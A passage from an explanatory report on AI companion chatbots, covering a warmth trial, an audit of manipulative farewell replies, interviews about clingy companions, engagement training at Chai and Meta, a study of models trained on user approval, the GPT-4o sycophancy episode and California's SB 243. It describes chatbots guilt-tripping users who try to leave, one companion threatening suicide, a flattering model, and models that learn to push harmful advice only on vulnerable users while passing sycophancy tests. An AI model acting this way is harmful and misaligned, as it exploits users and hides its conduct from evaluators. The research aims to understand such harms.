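| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmth |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmth |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

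People initially rated the warm chatbots as more engaging than the cold ones, but most of that gap closed over 20 sessions. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about three points out of 100 over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging, and the rest from people tiring of the warm ones.

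Short summaries of the trial tend to exaggerate this result. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen said that people "actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". The trial recorded what people said they were likely to do, but didn't track whether they did it. Participants were also paid for each session, so their return every weekday isn't evidence that they wanted the companionship.

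Reliance on an AI may be more closely related to wanting it than sadness is. The team also asked people whether they wished they could talk to the chatbot between sessions, and combined their answers with those to a question about using its information or advice. Warmth raised this score by only 2.71 points, while discussing personal matters instead of debating policy raised it by 8.61.

Most people in the memory group noticed that the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no effect on how much they liked it and little effect on most other outcomes. This may be partly because warm chatbots seemed more personalised even when they remembered nothing.

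### Saying goodbye

The trial had one test of attachment based on behavior rather than ratings. At the end, the team told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Of those who had talked to the chatbot for a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% of those in the single-session study. People who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9).

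This suggests that people will act on the distress they report. But saying goodbye isn't clearly tied to the chatbot's warmth, because the warm and cold groups overall didn't differ significantly in how often they did it (p = .389). Goodbyes were most common at a moderately warm dose, but also fairly common at the coldest. The team suspects that people with the coldest chatbot were curious to see how it would respond. Nearly 16% of them felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

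Some people also say goodbye out of politeness. More than a quarter did so after a single session, when they'd had little time to become attached.

### Moderate warmth had the largest effects

Liking, separation distress and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to about +0.5. At +1, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort some people feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that gushes or claims to have had a childhood may put people off in a similar way.

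This suggests that people resist an overly affectionate chatbot, which is somewhat reassuring. But that resistance would give them little protection against a company that had tuned its chatbot carefully, because people become most attached to roughly the version they like best.

Warmth also changed what people thought the chatbot was. On a scale from tool to friend, people who used the warm versions placed it 14.5 points closer to friend, although the average answer was still on the tool side. They also rated AI systems in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on really being conscious. People who had only one session did not show these shifts in belief about AI.

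### No gain in health

People felt about 2.9 points better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one. This advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health, mainly covering depression, anxiety and well-being, and another for social health, covering loneliness and social connections. Warmth changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations and social health by 0.05, and neither change was significant.

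The confidence intervals run from −0.10 to 0.06 for emotional health and from −0.04 to 0.13 for social health, so a large benefit or harm from warmth over one month is unlikely. A harm as small as the French loneliness trial was designed to detect is still possible.

After a month, people who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who had debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations (p = .037). To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, the team compared both groups with the people who'd had a single session. The personal group was no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was better off by 0.16 standard deviations. The team concludes that personal conversations are probably a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

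That conclusion rests on the comparison that wasn't randomised. If the people who joined the month-long trial were likely to improve anyway, perhaps because they had more free time or because a daily paid task gave them some structure, both topic groups should have improved by about 0.16. The personal conversations would then have done harm by cancelling that gain, and the numbers would be exactly the same. It is also hard to see why arguing about policy with a chatbot would improve anyone's emotional health, which is a reason to suspect that something else caused the improvement.

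### How 23% of people came to fit a "dependency" profile

Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each person, one in daily ratings of liking and one in weekly ratings of separation distress, and sorted people by whether each trend went up or down. This let them check whether the same people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which averages can't show.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
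|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The team describes the 23.4% whose distress rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. (Another version of the article puts this group at 23.0%.)

Some people would show both rising distress and falling liking even if wanting and liking had not meaningfully diverged in anyone. Distress rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%. If the two trends were unrelated, 29% of people would show both (0.682 × 0.425 = 0.29). The actual share was lower, at 23%, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together. That share alone is therefore not evidence of dependence. To judge dependence, we need to compare how often warm and cold chatbots produced the combination.

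They did, by a few percentage points. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be harmed. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk.

The version of the article with the 23.0% figure gives an odds ratio of 1.28 and a number needed to harm of 23. It doesn't print the two proportions behind them, but they can only be about 21% in the cold group and 25% in the warm group if they are also to fit the overall share. The calculation runs as follows:

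1. A proportion of 21% corresponds to odds of 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or 0.266.
2. Multiplying those odds by 1.28 gives 0.340.
3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a proportion of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%.
4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

So if 23 people switched from a cold chatbot to a warm one, about one more of them would fit the profile. The proportion is about 27% for people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and about 18% for people who debated policy with a cold one, so the equivalent number for that comparison is about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09). The version with the 23.4% figure gives very similar numbers needed to harm, 20 (from an odds ratio of 1.32) and 12.

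All these numbers are imprecise. If the 1,820 people who finished were spread evenly over the five doses, the warm and cold groups had about 730 people each, and the 95% confidence interval around a number needed to harm of 20 would be roughly 11 to 150. The analysis was exploratory, and the team used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

"Harm" is a misleading word here, because the profile consists only of two trends in questionnaire answers, and warmth had no measurable effect on health. The trends can also be any size, so a person whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by two would fit the profile. So did about 18% of the people who debated policy with a cold, formal chatbot. It seems unlikely that so many of them were becoming dependent on it, so the category probably includes a lot of ordinary fluctuation.

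The team also ran an analysis without the sorting, subtracting each person's trend in liking from their trend in distress. The gap was 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations larger in the groups with warm chatbots, personal topics or both. This is better evidence that warmth and personal conversation increase wanting relative to liking, but it still depends on separation distress being a good measure of wanting.

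### What the sadness ratings can show

The statement about sadness meant something different in the last week. On the first three Fridays, people knew they would talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but on the fourth they were about to lose it. The rise in separation distress came mostly from that final week. Someone who had been equally fond of the chatbot all month might well have reported little sadness until the end, so the rise doesn't show that attachment was growing.

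This also affects the dependency profile, because each person's trend in distress came from just four ratings. A jump in the last rating would tilt many people's trends upwards, whichever chatbot they had.

The six-point gap between warm and cold chatbots is much more reliable. Both groups finished on the same Friday and lost the same daily routine and pay, so these can't explain why people with warm chatbots were sadder. The team assigned levels of warmth at random, so warmth (or the flattery that came with it) very probably caused the difference.

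It is unclear how much a difference of six points on one question matters. The trial included no saliva samples or heart recordings, so it provides no evidence of a bodily response. A person can also be sorry that something has ended without a strong drive to get it back, as at the end of a good television series.

Fading enthusiasm isn't a sign of dependence either. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships, while attachment deepens. They argue that the chatbot relationships differ because understanding grows in healthy relationships, whereas their participants felt less understood over the month. Their ratings of feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warm chatbots.

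This argument is reasonable, and it is the best reason to think the pattern is unhealthy. But the decline may have more ordinary explanations. Many of the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, which could make them seem less understanding over time. Llama-3.1-70B was also far smaller than the leading models even in 2025, and people may have found its limits. A more capable chatbot might keep people feeling understood for longer, which could make the attachment healthier, or make it stronger without making it healthier.

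Other researchers question the language of addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that these bonds can be meaningful, but found that the studies demonstrate neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

There are signs that people who chose a companion for themselves react more strongly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes spikes in negative posts in a Reddit community for Character.AI users when the service went down. Some users described symptoms of withdrawal. These posts come from users who were upset enough to write, and people complain about outages of any service they use a lot. Still, the posts suggest that a month of assigned chats with a general sample could understate the effects on committed users.

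### Who responded most

People who already used AI heavily reported 11.4 points more separation distress than those who rarely or never used it, and scored 19.9 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Religious people and people from ethnic minorities also gave higher ratings on several measures. People with poorer social health at the start found the chatbots slightly less engaging than others did, but were slightly more inclined to seek AI companionship later.

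Kirk and colleagues describe such groups as more susceptible to AI's influence. That goes beyond the evidence, because a heavy user might rate any chatbot highly. If these groups were more vulnerable to AI companionship, the gap between a warm chatbot discussing personal matters and the other conditions should have been wider for them. The team ran 104 tests for such differences, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The trial may have been too small to detect them, but for now there is no good evidence that warmth affects lonely people or heavy users more than anyone else.

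### Why ratings of single chats favour warm models

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of individual replies or short conversations. Such judgements would miss how the warm chatbots' advantage in engagingness shrank during the trial. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold chatbots after one session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Helpfulness ratings for the two kinds of chatbot were almost the same at both times.

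Gausen likewise concludes that training on short-term preferences may select features that appeal at first but could harm users later. The trial supports the claim about initial appeal better than the claim about later harm, since it found no harm to health from warmth. Using month-long ratings would not entirely solve the problem. The warm chatbots were still ahead after 20 sessions, so a developer using those ratings would probably also choose a warm model, though with less confidence.

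Selection of this kind would push models towards moderate warmth rather than ever greater affection, because people disliked the most affectionate models. Attachment was also strongest at moderate warmth.

Models seem to have become more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama with a dose of 0.27, between the unsteered model and the dose with the largest effects.

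The trend is too steep to be chance, but an AI judge scored single replies, while relationships develop over many. The median also counts a little-used model as much as ChatGPT. And because the analysis ends in 2025, it can't show whether the models of late 2026 have reached the peak dose, passed it or become less relationship-seeking.

It also can't show why the models became warmer. Training on users' ratings would make them warmer, but so would a decision to give a chatbot more personality because customers found the old one dull. Only training on ratings would clearly count as selecting warmth for its effect on users.

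## Companion apps that resist goodbyes, and training for approval

In the British trial, people found a warm chatbot more engaging than a cold one, though the gap shrank over the month. Some companion apps also use a cruder way of holding attention, replying to a user's goodbye with a plea to stay or a hint at something left unsaid.

De Freitas and two colleagues documented these replies in 2025 by auditing six apps, then tested their effects in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. The replies kept people in the conversation longer, mostly by making them curious or annoyed. They worked even on people who had started using the chatbot minutes earlier, so this manipulation doesn't require a bond.

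### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In a preliminary study, nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps said they were leaving instead of just closing the app. This gives the app a chance to send one more message before they go.

For the audit, the researchers opened new accounts or fresh conversations, had four exchanges with the chatbot, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app. Two people sorted the 1,200 replies and judged 59% manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They judged none manipulative on Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness.

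The team's overall figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish brings it down to 31%. (An earlier version of the article gave 43%.)

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
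| Fear of missing out | Hints at a benefit or reward for staying | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or forbids leaving | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The replies came after only four exchanges, so they seem to be part of how these apps normally behave rather than something that develops in a long relationship. But the audit can't show where the behaviour came from. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A character may object to a goodbye because the user who wrote it wanted a jealous boyfriend. The audit also can't show what an app sends to someone who has used it for a year.

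Flourish shows that a company can build a companion app that doesn't resist goodbyes. But it is only one app, and it differs from the others in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the others resist goodbyes because their companies have a commercial interest in retaining users.

### What the replies did to people

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot, again called Jessie. The software then prompted them to choose and send one of three farewells. Jessie replied with a randomly assigned message, either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

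The table shows what they did next. Its last column comes from a separate experiment in which other people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to quit the app.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
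| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics increased the number of messages and words people sent and the time they spent. The widely quoted result that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). That figure is the increase over a neutral goodbye, so the ratio is nearer 16. It is large because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic got people to send three or four short messages, 17 words in all, and to stay about 80 seconds longer.

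Eighty seconds is a trivial loss. Losing that much every day would add up to about eight hours a year, but people would probably stop falling for the same line long before then.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The researchers asked people how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and tested whether curiosity, anger, guilt or enjoyment explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained it after the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the extra engagement.

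This kind of analysis can't establish causes, because people reported their feelings only after they had finished chatting. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence about enjoyment. It compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral one. People who got the fear-of-missing-out reply stayed longer and were more curious, averaging about 68 out of 100 compared with 51, but expected enjoyment averaged about 57 in both groups.

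The same experiment tested whether the tactic works better once people know the chatbot a little. Half the participants had chatted for 5 minutes before the goodbye and half for 15, and the length made no difference. Neither is long enough to form an attachment, so the tactic works without one, much as cliffhangers keep people watching a television series. The experiment doesn't show how attached users would react.

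The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot or offering to come back later, and 15% reacted with discomfort or irritation. A company that only counted messages would record these repeated goodbyes as successful engagement.

The experiment probably overstates how easily an app can delay someone's leaving in ordinary life. Participants said goodbye because the software told them to, not because they had decided to go, and they were sitting at a computer for a paid study with nothing more urgent to do. Someone with a bus to catch would be less likely to stay.

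Among strangers, the needy reply ("I exist solely for you") had the least effect of the five tactics on messages and time, and it made people less curious about what the chatbot would say next. De Freitas argues that a chatbot can hold users by triggering their caregiving system, and predicts that this works much better on users who already feel responsible for a companion. That may be true, but these experiments did not include such users.

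None of the experiments measured hormones or heart activity either. They show that a chatbot's message can lead people to act against their stated intentions, but not whether bonding physiology is involved.

### When manipulation costs the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app. Those who saw the restraint or emotional-neglect replies were far more inclined to quit the app than those who saw a neutral goodbye. They were also more inclined to warn others about it and to think the company deserved to be sued. Replies that pressured the user to respond also raised the intent to quit and to complain, but by less.

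The fear-of-missing-out message had none of these drawbacks. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more likely to want to quit or complain. So customers would tolerate the tactic that kept them longest. Market pressure might get rid of chatbots that pretend to grab users by the arm, but it would probably leave this tactic in place.

These are reactions to a few lines of text from an app that nobody was using. Someone who has confided in a companion app for months might forgive a needy message, or be much more upset by it.

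### Needy partners

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romance with a chatbot. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories in a diary. Nine of the 16 romances had lasted at least six months. Some were with companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, and others were with general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

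Several participants described companions that claimed to need care. One woman said hers kept asking whether she really loved it, despite her assurances. A man told his companion he was tired of studying, and it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it. People in the farewell experiments mostly dismissed this sort of appeal, but here the appeal changed the subject from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed insecurity.

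While one woman was visiting her boyfriend, her AI companion sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another companion picked arguments and then "blocked" its user, who had to win it back. She quickly used up her free messages during these quarrels and then had to pay for more. This is the study's clearest case of a relationship tactic that could earn money directly, although it doesn't show that the company started the quarrels for that purpose.

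The worst case involved a woman of 21 whose companion criticised her clothes and called her an idiot. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her and put her off trying another AI relationship. Another user had made the character, based on a figure in a novel who has a mental illness. The model may simply have been playing that part convincingly, which would be a failure of safeguards and not necessarily the result of training it to keep users.

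Chen and Hiniker call these behaviours "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define them as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The category is older than chatbots and includes "confirmshaming", where a website makes people click something like "No, I don't care about saving money" to decline an offer.

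The definition resembles exploitation of bonding physiology but requires no bodily response, so it is much easier to apply. A researcher can identify a pattern from chat logs and business models without a saliva sample. The researcher must still judge whose interest the behaviour serves, which isn't always clear from chat logs. One participant, for example, said the \$40 he spent on his companion was worth it because it helped his mental health.

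Interviews with sixteen people can't show how common this is. Some of them had posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which parts of their chats to share. The article also describes the companions as "designed to hold onto" users, which the interviews can't establish because users experienced being held onto but couldn't see how the system was designed.

### How training can select clinging without anyone asking for it

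A designer could produce clingy farewells by writing an instruction such as "try to keep the user talking". But they could also come out of training that nobody aimed at farewells. The process goes roughly like this, with made-up numbers:

1. A language model learns from human writing, which includes cliffhangers and desperate lovers as well as plain goodbyes. Suppose that 5% of its replies to a farewell are clingy.
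2. The company records what users do after each reply, such as writing again, pressing a thumbs-up button or coming back the next day.
3. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict that behaviour from the text of the reply. If people write again more often after clingy replies, the reward model will score such replies higher, even though nobody has told it what clinginess is.
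4. For each new message, the chatbot generates four possible replies, and the system sends the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the four is clingy is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Clingy farewells have almost quadrupled, and the chatbot itself hasn't changed.
5. Engineers then train the chatbot to imitate the winning replies, and repeat the process. If it imitated them perfectly, the share would reach 56% after the second round and 96% after the third.

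Reinforcement learning has the same effect more directly. Engineers adjust the model after each batch of scored replies, so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Real training is messier than this example because reward models make mistakes and companies usually combine several rewards, some of which penalize manipulation. But the example shows why a lack of bad intent isn't very reassuring.

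If a chatbot is rewarded when the user sends another message, any reply that ends the conversation scores badly, even a kind and sensible goodbye, while a reply that provokes an angry "I said I'm leaving" scores well. A reward based on users returning weeks later should eliminate the tactics that made people want to quit. But it might not eliminate the fear-of-missing-out message, which didn't put people off in the farewell experiments.

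### Companies that have published their engagement training

Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, described its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). Irvine, Boubert and colleagues labelled a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it. They trained a small reward model on millions of labelled replies and used it to choose among four candidate replies, as in the fourth step above. They didn't retrain the chatbot itself, but proposed trying that next.

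The method made conversations up to 70% longer. In another test, the company assigned groups of new users to chatbots with different reward models for 30 days and compared each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
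| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the comparison group, so a 30% increase in retention could mean 13 users in 100 staying instead of 10.

Choosing replies that kept people writing produced the longest conversations, but choosing replies that people didn't reject brought more of them back. Conversation length and retention are therefore partly separate, which is mildly reassuring because a company that cares about retention has some reason not to prolong every conversation. But Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone was better off, and people can return to something that does them no good.

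Chai also complicates the claim that engagement training causes manipulative farewells. It is the only one of the six audited apps whose engagement method is described here in detail, and it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies apart from Flourish. The company may have changed its method between 2023 and the audit in 2025. Still, a published goal of maximising engagement doesn't by itself predict how an app will respond when a user says goodbye.

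The most detailed recent account comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was "improving user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and depth is how much they use them if they use them at all. The team developed 15 versions of the model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. It compared each of those eight with its predecessor in a week-long randomised test on real users. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

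Meta's main reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team also trained models to predict what users would do. It used two of these predictions, whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help pick training examples. It decided against using the predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning because they were too easy to game.

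One reason was what Nie and colleagues call "ending bias". Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries like "have a good night" are common, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. This reward would also favour a charming goodbye, which conflicts with training the model to keep conversations going. Whether a chatbot tries to stop people leaving could therefore depend on which signal the company weights more heavily.

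Meta's experience also shows that training a model hard to maximize a reward can hurt the company. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher in about 71% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high rate. But depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in the test with real users, and the model had started to overuse emojis. The team then limited how far it optimized later versions for the reward model's scores.

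The team tracked many features of the model's replies, including emojis, refusals and a preachy tone. The article also mentions safety filters, but it doesn't report any measure of whether the characters pressured users to stay, or of how users fared. A week-long test would also miss the kind of slow decline in appeal that the British trial found. So Meta's article shows that the company selected replies for engagement and that engagement rose as a result, but it offers no evidence that the characters became clingy or that anyone was harmed.

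The cause of the manipulative farewells in the audited apps is still unknown. De Freitas and colleagues list training, developers' instructions and unplanned side effects of fine-tuning as possibilities, and they don't know whether the designers are aware of the behaviour.

### Models that learn which users to manipulate

An average rate of manipulation can hide how a system treats its most vulnerable users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training for approval can make a model behave badly with a few users while it behaves well with almost everyone else.

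Researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence. The model had already had safety training, and at first it behaved properly almost all the time. But when all of these users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in to temptation, it learned to do so within a few rounds.

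The team then set most of the users to prefer honest advice, leaving only 2% "gameable", meaning that they would approve of harmful replies. The model learned to identify those users from their character descriptions and encouraged only them. Telling the two groups apart earns the highest score, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the 98% and being honest with everyone would lose the approval of the 2%.

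Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no problem in the trained models. When 2% of users were gameable, the models scored the same as before training. The audit of farewells used new accounts with no history, and a similar audit would probably miss such behaviour too.

The obvious remedies helped only in part. Adding ordinary safety data to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores, which could give developers false confidence. The team also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a travel-booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

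Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, and the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answers, but the result suggests that looking for a stated intention to manipulate would be a poor way to detect manipulation.

The major weakness of this work is that no real people took part. The team deliberately wrote the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, although the result held when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. The experiments show what training on approval can do when some users reward bad behaviour. It is unknown how many real users do so, or how clearly they stand out. A companion app that remembers months of conversation would have much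 more information about a user than a short character description provides.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Half a year later, training for approval went wrong in a deployed model, though without the targeting. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after the rollout finished.

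OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User approval favoured the flattering model in training, where it served as a reward, and again in OpenAI's decision to launch it. By the company's account, its automated tests looked good and the small number of users who had tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

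OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help if people tire of flattery, but it didn't say it would stop training on ratings.

These statements show that OpenAI rewarded approval, noticed a warning sign and released the model anyway. They don't show that it intended to make ChatGPT flattering, and its published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. OpenAI itself is partly inferring that the ratings caused the problem, since it writes that they "likely" amplified it. The company had reasons to present its own failure as an accident, but it withdrew the update within days, which is hard to explain if it had wanted a flattering model.

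The episode shows that the five-step process above is realistic. A signal that looked harmless changed the personality of a product with 500 million weekly users, and the company's tests did not detect the change. However, OpenAI did not report that the update made ChatGPT beg users to stay, which is a different behavior from flattery.

### Losing GPT-4o

Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests. OpenAI (2026) said that some of these subscribers preferred the older model and had wanted more time to move over work such as developing creative ideas. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given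 day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, and the figure understates GPT-4o's appeal if most users had free accounts and couldn't choose it.

The sycophantic update was in use for only a few days, and the model people mourned was the version OpenAI went back to, so the update is probably not what made them dependent. Approval may well have shaped that version too, since OpenAI says it regularly trains its models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. How much this contributed to users' attachment, compared with the model's other qualities or habit, is not documented.

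OpenAI's actions are mixed evidence that it wanted to keep people hooked. It withdrew the model that its most devoted users wanted, which a company interested only in retention would be unlikely to do, but it later brought the model back for paying users.

The users' distress resembles separation distress because they could still use ChatGPT with newer models but wanted the old one. As after Replika's changes, users did not accept a substitute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports for Fortune that some tried to recreate it. They could try this because developers still had access to the model through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If these users were content with their own versions, they were attached to a personality that can be copied rather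 than to a particular service.

The Fortune headline also cites a psychologist's explanation that "feel-good hormones" make it hard to let go. That may be true, but it is a guess without hormone measurements from people who have lost a chatbot.

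## Laws and product rules for companion chatbots

Training can make a chatbot clingy or flattering without anyone intending it, so a company's good intentions are a weak safeguard. Since 2025, lawmakers in several places have written rules for companion chatbots. Most require operators to disclose that the chatbot is a machine, to respond to talk of suicide or to protect children. California considered limiting how chatbots encourage engagement, but dropped the idea before passing its first companion chatbot law.

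### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it probably covers some general assistants as well as apps like Replika. It excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that can't discuss anything outside the game, and simple voice assistants.

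The system must also have a "natural language interface". LOVOT and PARO don't speak, so the law seems to leave out the kind of robot used in most of the hormone studies.

Operators have five main duties or liabilities:

- **Disclosure.** They must state that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
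- **Self-harm.** They need a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
- **Known minors.** If they know a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
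- **Reporting.** From July 2027, they must report their protocols and their number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.
- **Lawsuits.** Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or \$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### What lawmakers removed from the bill

In July 2025, the bill still required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that sends an unprompted "I miss you" to an inactive user.

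| | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use | No limit |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For known minors, and for others only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Annual report | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | Number of crisis referrals, and the operator's protocols |
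| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Right to sue | Yes | Yes |

The change to the annual report replaced a count of how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a count of referrals. The original count would have given some information about the product's behavior, but the number of referrals is much harder to interpret because it rises both when more users are in distress and when the chatbot gets better at noticing distress.

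The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) acknowledges that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. According to CalMatters (2025), two child-safety groups switched their support to a stricter bill, AB 1064. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to show that a chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child.

### The first lawsuit

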